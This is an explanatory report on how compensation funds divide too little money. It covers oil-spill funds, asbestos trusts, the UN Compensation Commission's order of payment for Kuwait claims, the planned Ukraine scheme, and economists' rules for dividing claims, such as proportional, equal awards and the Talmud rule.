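# Who is paid first, and how much, when a compensation fund falls short

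## What happens when a compensation fund cannot pay everyone?

A compensation fund is a pool of money for the many people harmed by a single event or product. Governments have set up such funds after wars and oil spills, and American bankruptcy courts have approved trusts for people who fell ill from asbestos. The founders usually intend to compensate each person in full. Often they cannot, because the losses exceed the money in the fund, or because some of the money has not yet arrived. Someone must then decide who is paid first and how much of what each person is owed the fund will pay.

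Lawyers call the bodies that do this work mass-claims processes, or mass-claims bodies. Giroud and Moss (2024), in *Mass Claims Processes under Public International Law*, find no fixed definition in international law, but the term covers tribunals, commissions and administrative programmes that deal with many claims from one event. They date back to the Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States, under which one commission issued more than 500 awards over merchant ships that privateers had seized. After the Second World War, governments mostly turned to lump-sum agreements, in which the state responsible for the losses paid one amount and the victims' own government divided it. States made more than 200 such agreements between 1945 and 1995. This suited the paying state, which knew the total in advance, but victims generally got less than their full loss.

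A court hears one dispute at a time, relying on evidence the two sides bring, and the winner then has to collect. Mass-claims bodies sort claims into groups, hold few hearings, accept weaker proof from people who fled without their papers, and often search for evidence themselves. Van Houtte and Yi, in *Due Process in International Mass Claims* (2008), defend this as often the best justice possible in the circumstances, though they admit that a standard sum may not match what a particular person lost. Van Houtte had sat on several of these bodies. A more important difference when a fund is short of money is that its officials must consider how much each award leaves for other claimants, which a judge awarding a plaintiff a million dollars need not do.

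### From loss to payment

If a tanker spill fouls a fisherman's nets and his country belongs to the 1992 Fund, the *Claims Manual* (2019) of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) sets out the steps open to him. The 1992 Fund is an intergovernmental body financed by companies that receive oil by sea. The IOPC Funds are the 1992 Fund and a supplementary fund that some of its members have joined.

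A fisherman's loss is his ruined nets and the weeks without a catch. His claim is the figure he puts on that loss and sends, with his invoices and accounts, to the shipowner's insurer or the Fund. Experts check the figure, and the Fund's secretariat aims to give him a first view within six months. The insurer and the Fund then decide how much of the claim they accept, and that amount is his award. If he agrees, he signs a receipt and gets a payment. If he disagrees, he can send more evidence or go to court, but he must start a case within three years of the damage or lose his right to compensation.

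A claimant can receive less than they claimed because the fund awards less than the claim or because it pays less than the award. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, received claims for 352.5 billion dollars and awarded 52.4 billion, about 15 per cent, according to Giroud and Moss. Judgements about proof, value and the law produced that gap between claims and awards, and more money would not have closed it. A shortfall arises only between award and payment. It is the amount by which awards exceed the money available, either permanently or at a given date.

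The compensation scheme that European states are building for Ukraine has three bodies. The Council of Europe's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explain that a register records claims and evidence without judging their merits or value, a commission will decide the awards, and a fund will pay them. The register had 210,000 claims in 44 categories by November 2026, according to Cunningham's *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (2026). The commission needs 25 ratifications before it can exist. Nine states and the European Union had ratified by mid-September, according to h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026). The fund does not exist yet, and under the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), no member except Russia has to finance the awards. Naiduk's *War compensations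 for Ukrainians* (2026) reported that after more than four years of war, the people affected had received no compensation.

### Three kinds of shortage

A fund's fixed limit can be too low to cover every award. The 1992 Fund limits total compensation for one spill to 203 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), whatever the size of the ship. That limit includes whatever the shipowner's insurer pays, and was worth about 284 million dollars at the 2016 exchange rate in the IOPC Funds' manual. If the awards from one spill come to 400 million special drawing rights, the other 197 million will go unpaid, however long claimants wait. Countries that joined the supplementary fund have a limit of 750 million, so shortfalls are rarer there.

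A fund can fall short because its income arrives too slowly. The UN Compensation Commission drew its income from a share of Iraq's oil exports, which had stopped when the United Nations was planning the commission. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19* (1991) forecast that approved claims would "at any given time far exceed the resources of the Fund". A fund in this position may eventually be able to pay everyone if the income continues.

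A fund may also not know the total of the claims it will face. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes it in, so a trust for its victims has to share out money today without knowing how many more people will fall ill. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust in the United States works from estimates and pays every claimant a percentage of the claim's value. The trustee cut that percentage from 8% to 7% on 23 June 2023, according to the trust's *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023).

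A fund can have more than one of these problems. The asbestos trust has limited assets and an unknown number of claimants, and the 1992 Fund does not know the total of claims in the first months after a spill. The problems are still worth distinguishing because they hurt people in different ways. If a fixed sum is too small, somebody has to lose money. If income arrives slowly, people wait longer to be paid. When the total is unknown, officials may pay early claimants too generously and leave too little for later ones, or be too cautious and withhold money from people who need it now.

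### Six tools

Fund managers have six main tools for dealing with a shortage, and one example can illustrate most of them. The IOPC Funds' *Guidance for Member States* (2014) describes a hypothetical spill with 435 million in claims and 310 million to pay them. The government claims 184 million, mostly for cleaning the shore. Fishing, tourism and other private businesses claim the remaining 251 million. This section assumes that every claim succeeds in full.

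Proportional cuts, which lawyers call pro rata payment, are one of several ways to divide too little money. They give every claim in a group the same percentage of its award. Here that is 310 divided by 435, or about 71 per cent, which the Funds round to 70. The 1992 Fund must divide a fixed sum this way because the treaty text, reprinted in British legislation under the title *Overall Limit on Liability of Fund*, provides that the proportion between award and payment "shall be the same for all claimants".

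Priority means paying one group in full, or up to a set amount, before another. If the private businesses come first, they get their whole 251 million, and the government gets the remaining 59 million, about 32 per cent of its award.

Subordination produces the same figures by placing a claimant behind the rest. A law can require this, or the claimant can promise it. Britain, Japan, France and South Korea each agreed to let private claimants go ahead of them after large spills, a practice that the IOPC Funds call "standing last in the queue". The promise helps the others much only if the claim placed last is large. In a second version of the example, the government holds just 24 million of the 435 million in claims, and standing last raises everyone else's payment from about 71 to 75 per cent of their claims.

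A ceiling limits how much one claimant may receive, or how much of its claim the fund counts. Suppose one hotel company claims 60 million, and the fund counts no more than 20 million for any private business. The limit does not apply to the government, and no other business reaches it. The total counted falls to 395 million, and the rate for all other claimants rises from 71 to 78 per cent. The hotel company gets about 16 million instead of about 43 million.

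A reserve is money held back for claims not yet filed or decided. The committee in charge of the 1992 Fund usually adds a margin of 5 to 10 per cent to the claims it expects. With a 10 per cent margin, the fund has to allow for 478.5 million in claims from the imaginary spill, so it can start by paying only about 65 per cent.

A round of payment is a partial payment to every eligible claimant. If the extra claims never appear, a second round can raise everyone from 65 to 71 per cent of their award. A round that pays 6 per cent of each award gives most of its money to the largest awards. A round that pays everyone the same sum favours claimants with small awards, because 10,000 dollars covers all of a 10,000-dollar award but only 1 per cent of a million-dollar one.

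### Paid late or paid less

A claimant who receives 70 dollars of a 100-dollar award this year may still be owed the other 30 or may never receive it, depending on the fund. Under the United Nations' 1991 plan for claims against Iraq, the unpaid part of each award would remain a debt if the Commission paid only percentages. If the 1992 Fund pays only part of a fisherman's claim because of its limit, the Fund does not owe the rest.

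Delay has a price too, and economists measure it with present value, the sum today that is worth as much as a payment in the future. The formula is

A / (1 + r)^t

where A is the payment, r the yearly interest rate and t the number of years until it arrives. Take 100 dollars that a fund pays after 20 years without interest. At 3 per cent a year, 1.03 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 1.81, and 100 divided by 1.81 is about 55 dollars. Such a fund can truthfully report that it paid the award in full, and the victim is no better off than someone who took 55 per cent on the first day.

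The same calculation shows when a reduced payment now is better than full payment later. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 70 dollars now is worth more than 100 dollars later if the wait is longer than about twelve years. Paying in rounds reduces the loss from delay. For example, 50 dollars now and 50 after ten years have a present value of about 87 dollars. If the fund adds interest at the same rate r, then by this calculation claimants lose nothing by waiting.

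The result depends heavily on r, and 3 per cent suits a claimant with savings. A fisherman who must borrow at 10 per cent to replace his nets should use 10 per cent, and at that rate 100 dollars paid after 20 years is worth about 15 today. The formula also leaves out the risk that a claimant dies or goes bankrupt while waiting. To prevent undue financial hardship, the IOPC Funds may pay a claimant provisionally before a final agreement, but they attach tighter conditions when the money may not cover all claims.

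### The order of decisions

Payment rules can treat every award alike and still favour whoever gets an award early. If a fund pays each award in full on the day of the decision until the money runs out, the order of decisions acts as an unwritten priority rule. The people whose files officials open first get everything and the last get nothing, even though the fund's rules don't rank one victim above another.

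Real funds rarely go that far, but some claimants still wait longer or receive less because of the order in which claims are decided. The US September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF, 2026) had received 108,365 claims by the end of March 2026 and had issued first decisions on 73,652. It was then sending award decisions to people who had filed before December 2024, a wait of about sixteen months. At the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2015), the payment date can also change the amount, because the trust tells claimants who ask for individual review that it applies the percentage in force on the day it pays. When that percentage fell in June 2023, the payment on a claim the trust valued at 100,000 dollars dropped from 8,000 dollars to 7,000.

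Sometimes the order is deliberate. The United Nations' 1991 report recommended dealing with small claims by individuals before those of companies and foreign governments. According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanisms*, the Commission later paid large awards in successive rounds, taking claimants "in the order in which they had been approved". At other times the order depends on who is best prepared. The IOPC Funds warn that the speed of an oil-spill claim depends largely on how soon the claimant supplies the information. This gives a company with an accounts department an advantage over an individual boat owner.

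If a fund decides every claim before paying anyone, it knows the total it owes, but every claimant has to wait for the slowest decision. To pay sooner, the fund can hold a reserve for undecided claims, or top up early payments if it later raises the percentage of each claim it pays.

Ukraine's claimants may face an unusual version of this problem, because the commission may decide claims for years before there is money to pay them. The register began taking claims from individuals long before it opened some categories for the Ukrainian state and for companies in late August 2026, according to h.ua. Under the Council of Europe's convention, the commission's council will set the order of priority for reviewing and deciding claims, but the convention contains no order of payment. The members' assembly may take up the mechanics of payment once there is money.

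## Whom did the UN Compensation Commission pay first?

The UN Compensation Commission paid individuals with small claims first. Its Governing Council, whose fifteen members were the states then sitting on the UN Security Council, chose the order of payment in March 1994, two months before the Commission approved its first awards. Between 1999 and 2009, the Council rewrote the rules for later payments six times. Ukraine's claims commission may start work without an order of payment.

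### The plan of May 1991

The priority for small claims began as a suggestion that they be reviewed first, in paragraph 24 of the UN Secretary-General's report of May 1991. In paragraph 28, on payment, he named no group that should be paid first. He left the Council to decide whether to pay claims in full or pay only a percentage. He suggested that it consider the size of claims and how much each country had lost, and thought it might have to treat Kuwait separately.

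He also recommended that each government collect its people's claims and send them in together. He warned that separate filing would mean "tens of thousands of claims", which could take a decade or more and put small claimants at a disadvantage. His forecast was far too low, and the Commission's final report, in Gaffey (2022), *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*, gives the total as about 2.7 million claims.

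### Six categories of claim

The Council sorted claims into six categories and treated A, B and C as urgent. The counts and awards below come from the final report, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Category | Who claimed, and for what | Successful claims | Awards (million dollars) | Average award (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 852,499 | 3,150 | 3,700 |
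| B | People with a serious injury, or whose spouse, child or parent was injured or died | 3,935 | 13 | 3,400 |
| C | Individuals with losses up to 100,000 dollars | 672,519 | 5,189 | 7,700 |
| D | Individuals with losses above 100,000 dollars | 10,673 | 3,520 | 330,000 |
| E | Companies and state-owned enterprises | 3,703 | 26,423 | 7.1 million |
| F | Governments and international organisations, including for environmental damage | 290 | 14,087 | 48.6 million |
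| All | | 1,543,619 | 52,383 | 33,900 |

Category A awards were fixed sums, regardless of what the person had left behind. The standard amounts were 2,500 dollars for an individual and 5,000 for a family. The UN Compensation Commission's *Multi-Category Claims* (1994) mentions 4,000 and 8,000 dollars for people who agreed to file no other claim, which helps to explain the average of 3,700.

Category B paid 2,500 dollars for a death or serious injury, up to 10,000 dollars per family. The average award for death and injury was therefore slightly lower than the average for having to leave. Where the real loss was greater, the Council treated the payment as interim relief, and the family could claim the rest in another category.

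Categories A, B and C accounted for 99 per cent of the successful claims and 16 per cent of the money, about 8.35 billion dollars. In 2000 the Council awarded 14.7 billion dollars to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, Kuwait's national oil company, for lost oil production and sales. This was the Commission's largest award, according to the UN Compensation Commission (2013), and it was larger than the awards to all 1.5 million individuals combined.

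By paying the urgent categories (A to C) first, the Council sent most of the early money to people from countries other than Kuwait, which Iraq had occupied. Claims that Kuwait submitted accounted for 27 per cent of the money awarded in categories A to C, but 88 per cent in D to F. More than half of the category A money went to people whose claims came through Egypt, India, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh.

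### The first 100,000 dollars

The UN Compensation Commission set its first payment rule in decision 17, *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanism* (1994). Each successful claimant in categories A, B and C would get 2,500 dollars, or the whole award if it was smaller, before anyone else got anything. The rule rests on two principles. Categories A, B and C should have priority in both review and payment, and people in a similar position within a category should get equal treatment, as far as feasible, "regardless of the chronological order in which their claims are decided".

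The UN Compensation Commission's *Carta de fecha 25 de marzo de 1994 dirigida al Presidente* (1994), a letter to the Security Council, conveys the members' concern that the fund did not have enough money to cover the first awards. Payments nonetheless began in June 1994. In the first phase, the Commission eventually paid more than 3 billion dollars to about 1.5 million people. It had paid all category B awards in full by the end of 1996.

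The sixth paragraph of decision 17, in the same letter, set out what should happen next. Once everyone in the urgent categories had received the first 2,500 dollars, the fund would save until it could pay at least 5,000 dollars on every approved claim in all six categories. Any money beyond that would go to governments in proportion to their claimants' unpaid awards. This pro rata rule would have favoured Kuwait, whose claimants ended up with 79 per cent of all the money awarded.

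The Council set that rule aside before using it. Under decision 73, the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the priority of payment and payment mechanism* (1999), it paid up to 25,000 dollars on each award in one round and up to 75,000 in the next. Companies and governments now received payments too, because the Council wanted to give them "meaningful compensation". Still, the two sums added up to the 100,000-dollar limit of category C, so two rounds were enough to pay the small claims in full.

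If a shopkeeper had a category C award of 60,000 dollars and a construction firm had an award of 50 million, both approved by 1999, the shopkeeper would have received 2,500 dollars in the first phase and the firm nothing. After the 25,000-dollar round, the shopkeeper would have had 27,500 dollars and the firm 25,000. After the next round, the shopkeeper would have had the full 60,000 and the firm 100,000, or 0.2 per cent of its award. A company with an award of 60,000 dollars would also have been paid in full by then, so from 1999 the size of an award mattered more than its category.

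The Council hoped to finish categories A and C by the end of 2002. It did so by September 2000 for everyone who had filed on time and whom the governments could find.

### Awards in the millions

The third phase began the next month and covered categories D, E and F. The UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the priority of payment and payment mechanism* (2002), a printed version of Decision 100, raised the first payment to 5 million dollars, minus whatever the claimant had received in the second phase. Rounds of 10 million followed, in the order the Council had approved the claims. First payments on new awards came before further payments on old ones, and claims for monitoring environmental damage were paid before other claims at each step.

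The construction firm from the example would have received 5 million dollars in its first payment and reached 50 million after five more rounds. At 10 million dollars a quarter, the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation's award would have taken more than 360 years to pay off. An award of that size clearly required a further rule, which the Council had left itself room to write later.

By October 2005 this phase had made 9.2 billion dollars available to 7,921 claimants, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *United Nations Compensation Commission Pays Out $654 Million* (2005). The first two phases had needed 8.4 billion dollars for 1.5 million claimants.

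### After Iraq's share fell to 5 per cent

The fund's income depended on a percentage of Iraq's oil exports that the Security Council could change. It started at 30% and fell to 25% in December 2000 to leave more for Iraqis' humanitarian needs. According to the UN (2004), the Security Council reduced it to 5% on 22 May 2003, when it lifted sanctions.

Kuwait, which had most of the large awards, worried that payments would stop. In reply, UN officials described a planned account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from which 5 per cent of the oil revenue would pass automatically to the Commission, according to MEED's *UN reassures Kuwait over Gulf war compensation* (2003). The account was meant to keep payments going but would not make them larger, and by then the Commission had awarded 46.3 billion dollars.

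The Council responded with decision 197. It restated the terms a year later in the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the extension of the temporary payment mechanism* (2004). The fund would release no more than 200 million dollars a quarter. It would pay each newly approved claimant up to 100,000 dollars, then make further rounds of 100,000 until the quarter's money ran out. It could not pay more toward one award until it had paid at least as much toward every other unpaid award. This resembles the equal awards rule, under which everyone gets the same sum, capped at their award.

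The new rounds treated claimants alike if their awards were approved from June 2003 onwards, but the size of a first payment now depended heavily on the date of approval. Under decision 100, a company with an $8 million award approved in March 2003 could expect a first payment of $5 million. If the same award was approved in June, the first payment was $100,000. This is hard to reconcile with the 1994 principle, although the words "to the extent feasible" gave the Council some justification.

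The gap narrowed in September 2005. The Commission had finished deciding claims, and oil income was higher than expected, at about 120 million dollars a month. The Council removed the quarterly limit under decision 253 and released everything in the fund. The next payment was 654 million dollars. After that, every claimant approved since June 2003 with an award of 9.5 million dollars or less had been paid in full.

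In December 2005 only 85 claims still had unpaid balances, but these totalled 32.4 billion dollars, or 62 per cent of everything awarded, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Governing Council of United Nations Compensation Commission Has Concluded Its Fifty-Eighth Session* (2005). At 120 million dollars a month, the fund would have needed until 2028 to pay them off.

Decision 256, from the same session, raised the payment per claim in each round to 2 million dollars. It also gave priority to claims with less than 500 million outstanding and to claims for repairing environmental damage. The Commission had reviewed the environmental claims last, so the governments that filed them had waited longest for a decision. In one round in 2009, the nine biggest ordinary claims received 2 million dollars each, while the one remaining priority claim could receive up to 282 million, according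 to the UN Compensation Commission's *Governing Council United Nations Compensation Commission Concludes* (2009).

According to the UN Compensation Commission (2010), the fund had paid all environmental awards by January 2010, and the nine remaining claims were all Kuwait's. Under decision 267, the fund paid these in rounds of 10 million dollars each quarter, repeated until it was empty. When claimants receive equal sums, the smallest balance is paid off first and the largest last. By July 2013 only the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation was still owed money, a total of 10.1 billion dollars.

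### The last claimant

Payments then came quickly for a while. The corporation received $1.07 billion of its award in July 2013 and $1.24 billion that October, according to UN News' *UN panel pays out over $1.2 billion in reparations* (2013). After another billion-dollar payment in October 2014, $4.6 billion remained unpaid, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *United Nations Compensation Commission Pays Out US$1.06 Billion* (2014).

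Payments then stopped for more than three years. Iraq, which was fighting Islamic State (Da'esh), asked to postpone its deposits. Kuwait supported the first request, and the Council granted three postponements of about a year each. The UN Compensation Commission's *Resumption of deposits to the Compensation Fund* (2017) records the terms that Iraq proposed and Kuwait accepted for restarting deposits. Iraq would deposit 0.5 per cent of its oil proceeds in 2018, 1.5 per cent in 2019 and 3 per cent from 2020. By July 2021 the balance owed had fallen to 1.1 billion dollars, according to AP's *UN panel pays $600M to Kuwait oil firm for invasion by Iraq* (2021). The Commission paid the final 629 million dollars on 13 January 2022.

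The present-value formula gives a rough cost for this delay. Assume that money is worth 3 per cent a year. About 3.5 billion dollars of the award had arrived before July 2013, and treating it as if it came at once in 2000 keeps the estimate of the loss low. The other 11.2 billion came as roughly 2.3 billion in 2013, 4.3 billion in 2014, 4.0 billion from 2018 to 2021 (counted here as if it all came in 2020) and 0.6 billion in 2022. In billions of dollars, its value in 2000 was

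2.3 / 1.03^13 + 4.3 / 1.03^14 + 4.0 / 1.03^20 + 0.6 / 1.03^22 ≈ 6.9

So the delay cost the corporation at least 4.3 billion dollars, and the award was worth at most 71 per cent of its face value on the day the Council made it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, it was worth about 58 per cent. The damage dates from 1990 and 1991. Discounted back to 1991 at the lower rate, the award was worth about 54 per cent of its face value.

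Delay also reduced the value of small claimants' awards. A family that fled in August 1990 and received its award in 1998 got about 79 per cent of the value by the same measure, and the loss from waiting eight years was probably greater for a family without savings.

### How much of the delay came from priority

The priority for small claims explains only a modest part of the large claimants' wait. The first 8.35 billion dollars the fund collected was just enough to pay categories A to C. Under a pro rata rule, that money would have paid every claimant 16 per cent of their award, or 400 dollars on an award of 2,500 dollars. Under strict priority, it would have paid the small claimants in full and left companies, governments and large individual claimants with nothing. As a group, the large claimants could therefore fall behind by at most 16 per cent of their awards, and they caught up as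 later money went to them alone.

Reversing the order would have hurt individuals far more. The awards in categories D, E and F came to 44.0 billion dollars. The fund had paid out 43.5 billion by October 2013 and made its next payment, of 1.03 billion, on 23 January 2014, according to ASIL. If the large claims had been paid first, 1.5 million people would have received nothing until 2014.

The order in which claims were reviewed may have delayed companies more than the order in which they were paid. Their governments had until July 1994 to file. According to the UN Compensation Commission's published list of decisions, the first batches of company claims were approved only in 1998, apart from one claim approved in 1996 for controlling blown-out oil wells. Some of that wait was unavoidable, because the Commission had to examine each company's claim individually and many were complex.

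The larger causes of delay were Iraq's falling contribution and paying the big awards in equal rounds. The equal rounds delayed the oil company a lot, because everyone with a smaller balance was paid in full first.

### Full payment without interest

The fund did not cut any awards pro rata. It paid $52.33 billion of the $52.38 billion awarded, or 99.9 per cent, and most of the unpaid $50 million was for people whom the governments never found. The Council saved money on two things that claimants had hoped to receive on top of their awards.

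In December 1992 the Governing Council promised claimants interest on their awards from the date of the loss to the date of payment, at a rate high enough to make up for the loss of use of the money. Interest would be paid after the principal, meaning the award itself, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Awards of Interest* (1993). The Council put off deciding how to calculate the interest for more than twelve years. In March 2005, under decision 243, it decided to pay none, according to the Commission's *Governing Council of United Nations Compensation Commission Has Concluded Its Fifty-Fifth Session* (2005).

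Gaffey gives the lack of money as a main reason, along with the time and staff it would take to pay interest to every successful claimant. At 3 per cent, a year's interest on the $32.4 billion outstanding in December 2005 would have been about $970 million, two-thirds of the fund's yearly income at the time.

But a shortage in 2005 did not by itself rule out interest, since none was due until the fund had paid all the awards. Simple interest of 3 per cent from 2000 on the oil company's award alone would have come to at least 5.5 billion dollars. Iraq would have needed more than two further years to deposit that sum at 600 million dollars a quarter, the size of the payment in July 2021. By refusing interest, the Council spared Iraq this cost and left the claimants to bear it, especially those with the largest awards.

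The Council also saved money by not covering the cost of preparing claims. It had never offered to cover this cost for categories A, B and C, and in 1991 it told category C claimants that it would not pay their lawyers. It began discussing the question for the larger claims in June 1992. In June 2005, in decision 250, it decided not to consider the matter further, citing the lack of adequate funds and the approaching end of its review. A company that had hired accountants and lawyers to prove a loss in occupied Kuwait had to pay their fees itself. It could fairly object that the Council waited until almost every claim was decided before saying so. In the Council's defence, paying those fees would have delayed the remaining awards further, and in 2005 the unpaid balance was equal to more than twenty years of income.

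### The price of speed

The Commission could not examine every claim in detail and still pay 1.5 million people quickly, so for categories A and C it used methods designed for large numbers of similar claims. It reviewed most category B claims one by one because there were few of them. Claimants had to state that they had not claimed for the same loss before, and governments had to confirm this as far as they knew.

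In 2003 it emerged that some people had received money twice and that some relatives had each claimed for the same loss. An investigation found $82.9 million in duplicate or excessive awards across about 30,000 claims. The Commission had already paid out $74.9 million of this. It asked the 70 governments and other bodies concerned to recover the money from claimants, but most had little success, largely because so many years had passed. The Council then deducted some of the missing money from awards it still owed to the governments themselves. The Commission wrote off the remaining $30.1 million.

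The write-off equals 0.06 per cent of all awards. Even the original 82.9 million dollars works out at about 54 dollars for each successful claim in categories A and C. If checking each file had cost more than that, the checks would have cost more than the errors did, and the other 98 per cent of claimants would have waited longer. On these numbers, the faster method was a good choice.

This later delayed some payments. In December 2005 the Commission's executive secretary suspended payment on a group that officials called "repayable claims" and planned further checks for duplicates, according to the UN Compensation Commission (2005). Recovery also fell unevenly on governments, because the Council could make deductions only from those that still had awards of their own to collect.

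### Money that passed through governments

The Commission paid individuals through the government or international organisation that had filed their claims. That body then had to find each person and hand over the money. This saved the Commission from making 1.5 million payments itself, but it meant that the Commission recorded awards as paid before claimants had received the money.

The Council foresaw this risk in decision 18, which it adopted with the first payment rule in 1994. The decision gave governments six months to distribute each payment and three more to report on it. Governments could deduct a fee to cover their costs, up to 1.5 per cent in categories A to C and 3 per cent in the others, so a 2,500-dollar award could shrink by 37.50 dollars. A government that paid in its own currency had to tell the Council which exchange rate it would use, because a poor rate would reduce the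 award further.

The rules became stricter over time, as the UN Compensation Commission's *Distribution of Compensation Awards by Submitting Entities* explains. From 1998 a government had to return any money it had not handed over within twelve months. The Council later decided to suspend payments to governments that failed to report or return money on time, and from September 2003 it required audit certificates. According to Gaffey, every government and organisation eventually met its reporting duties. This is good evidence that the accounts were complete, but weaker evidence about how long claimants waited, because a government that reported late could still count as compliant.

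Filing through governments was harder for people who had no state to act for them. Three UN agencies could submit claims for such people, but many claims came late. In March 2005, the Council considered a batch in which the Palestinian Authority had filed 19,364 late claims. The Commission's reviewers found that only 4,724 met the test for late filing, which concerned whether the person had a full chance to claim on time. The Council approved 4,417 of these, for an average of about 15,900 dollars each. By then the fund was paying up to 100,000 dollars at a time, so a typical award in this group needed only one payment. That payment came several years after the Commission had finished paying most people in the same category.

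If a government could not find a claimant, the Commission held the returned money until 30 September 2006. Claimants traced after that date had lost the right to it. The fund never paid 34.4 million dollars in category A awards, equal to about 9,300 average awards, mostly because governments could not find the claimants.

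## What formulas divide too little money among many claims?

After an oil spill, a fund has 120,000 dollars and owes 300,000: 30,000 to a street trader, 90,000 to a fisherman and 180,000 to a hotel. Depending on the formula, the trader could get the full 30,000 or nothing. From here on, amounts in this example are in thousands of dollars.

Economists call this a claims problem. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980; published in a journal in 1982) put it in mathematical form. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) used that form to solve an old puzzle about debts. Most of the later results below come from a survey, *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014).

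The problem is to divide an amount of money E among claims c1 to cn, whose total C is larger than E. A rule is a formula that sets each claimant's payment. No payment can be negative or larger than the claim, and the payments must add up to E. The economists assume that every claim is valid, so their "claim" is what a compensation fund calls an award. They use "award" for the payment itself, hence the name of the equal awards rule. In this report, an award is still the amount the fund owes.

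### Five rules

The table shows what each rule pays on an award of c, with the percentage of the award in brackets. The fund adjusts the number λ (lambda) until the payments add up to E.

| Rule | Payment on an award of c | Trader (30) | Fisherman (90) | Hotel (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | λ × c | 12 (40%) | 36 (40%) | 72 (40%) |
| Equal awards | The smaller of c and λ | 30 (100%) | 45 (50%) | 45 (25%) |
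| Equal losses | The larger of c − λ and 0 | 0 (0%) | 15 (17%) | 105 (58%) |
| Talmud, if E is at most half of C | The smaller of c/2 and λ | 15 (50%) | 45 (50%) | 60 (33%) |
| Strict priority, smallest first | The smaller of c and the money left | 30 (100%) | 90 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

The proportional rule is pro rata payment. Here λ is E divided by C, or 120/300, so everyone gets 40 per cent of their claim. Aumann and Maschler explain that the rule treats every dollar of debt alike, whoever holds it. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne write in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) that it is the rule most used in practice.

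Under the equal awards rule, everyone receives the same sum, λ, or their full award if that is smaller. An equal split of 120 would give each claimant 40, but the trader's award is only 30. The fisherman and the hotel split the remaining 10, so they receive 45 each. The Jewish scholar Maimonides adopted this rule for debts in the twelfth century. Thomson reports that no other rule spreads payments as evenly.

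The equal losses rule divides the shortfall of 180. An equal split would take 60 from each claimant, but the trader has only 30 to lose. The other two split the remaining 150, losing 75 each, so the fisherman gets 15 and the hotel 105. Maimonides used this approach for an auction in which every bidder backs out, with the bidders sharing the seller's loss equally and none paying more than their bid. The rule suits people who must contribute to a loss better than people who have suffered one, because it leaves those with the smallest awards nothing.

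The Talmud rule comes from an example in the Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law, in which a man dies owing three creditors 100, 200 and 300. If he leaves 100, each creditor gets a third of it. If he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which is proportional. If he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. Aumann and Maschler found one rule that produces all three answers. When the money is no more than half of the total debt, the rule divides it equally, except that nobody gets more than half of what they are owed. When there is more money, the rule divides the losses equally, except that nobody loses more than half of what they are owed.

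In the example, half of the total claims is 150, so a fund of 120 falls in the lower range. The trader's payment stops at 15 and the fisherman's at 45, and the hotel gets the remaining 60. If the fund held 210, the shortfall would be 90. The trader would lose 15, the most the rule allows, and the other two would lose 37.5 each. The payments would be 15, 52.5 and 142.5.

Aumann and Maschler came to this rule through game theory, but they also found a reason for it in another Talmudic case. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it and the other half. The second person concedes half the garment, so only the other half is in dispute. They split that half equally, which leaves them with three quarters and one quarter. The Talmud rule is the only one that divides the combined share of every pair of claimants in this way. For example, the trader and the fisherman receive 60 between them.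 The trader's award is 30, so the trader concedes the other 30. The fisherman's award is more than 60, so he concedes nothing. They split the disputed 30, which gives the trader 15 and the fisherman 45.

Strict priority pays claimants in full one after another, so the order determines how much each receives. Paying the largest award first would give all 120 to the hotel. If the fund drew the order by lot, the average payments over all six possible orders would be 15, 45 and 60. These averages match the Talmud rule partly by luck. For the man who leaves 200, they are about 33, 83 and 83, compared with 50, 75 and 75 in the Talmud.

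### What most of the rules have in common

Economists compare rules by the properties they satisfy. One property, equal treatment of equals, requires that two people with the same award get the same payment. The first four rules in the table satisfy it because each person's payment depends only on their award and on λ, which is the same for everyone. Strict priority violates it if the order depends on names or filing dates.

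Paying the smallest award first can treat equal claims equally if tied claimants share, but it also lets a small change in one award cause a large change in payments. Suppose a fund has 90 to pay awards of 90 and 91. The first claimant gets 90 and the second gets nothing. If an official had valued the second loss at 89, the second claimant would have received 89 and the first only 1. Economists exclude such jumps by requiring continuity, which means that a small change in the awards or the money changes payments only slightly. The jumps are a serious problem for a compensation fund because officials can easily misjudge a loss by 2 per cent.

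A rule is consistent if, after some claimants take their payments and leave, applying it again to the remaining money and claimants changes nobody's payment. Under the proportional rule, the hotel leaves with 72. The other 48 is 40 per cent of the remaining awards, so the trader and the fisherman still get 12 and 36. A fund with a consistent rule can settle with one group and close its files without reopening anyone else's.

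Some compromises that look reasonable are inconsistent. Suppose the hotel's lawyers want equal losses, the trader wants equal awards, and the fund pays the average of the two, which is 15, 30 and 75. If the hotel takes its 75 and leaves, dividing the remaining 45 by the same method gives the trader 11.25 instead of 15. Thomson reports that every weighted average of these two rules is inconsistent in this way, unless all the weight is on one of them.

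The mathematician Peyton Young proved in 1987 that a rule satisfies equal treatment, continuity and consistency only if, like the first four in the table, it bases each payment on the award and a single λ. This excludes strict priority but leaves infinitely many formulas.

### Splitting and merging

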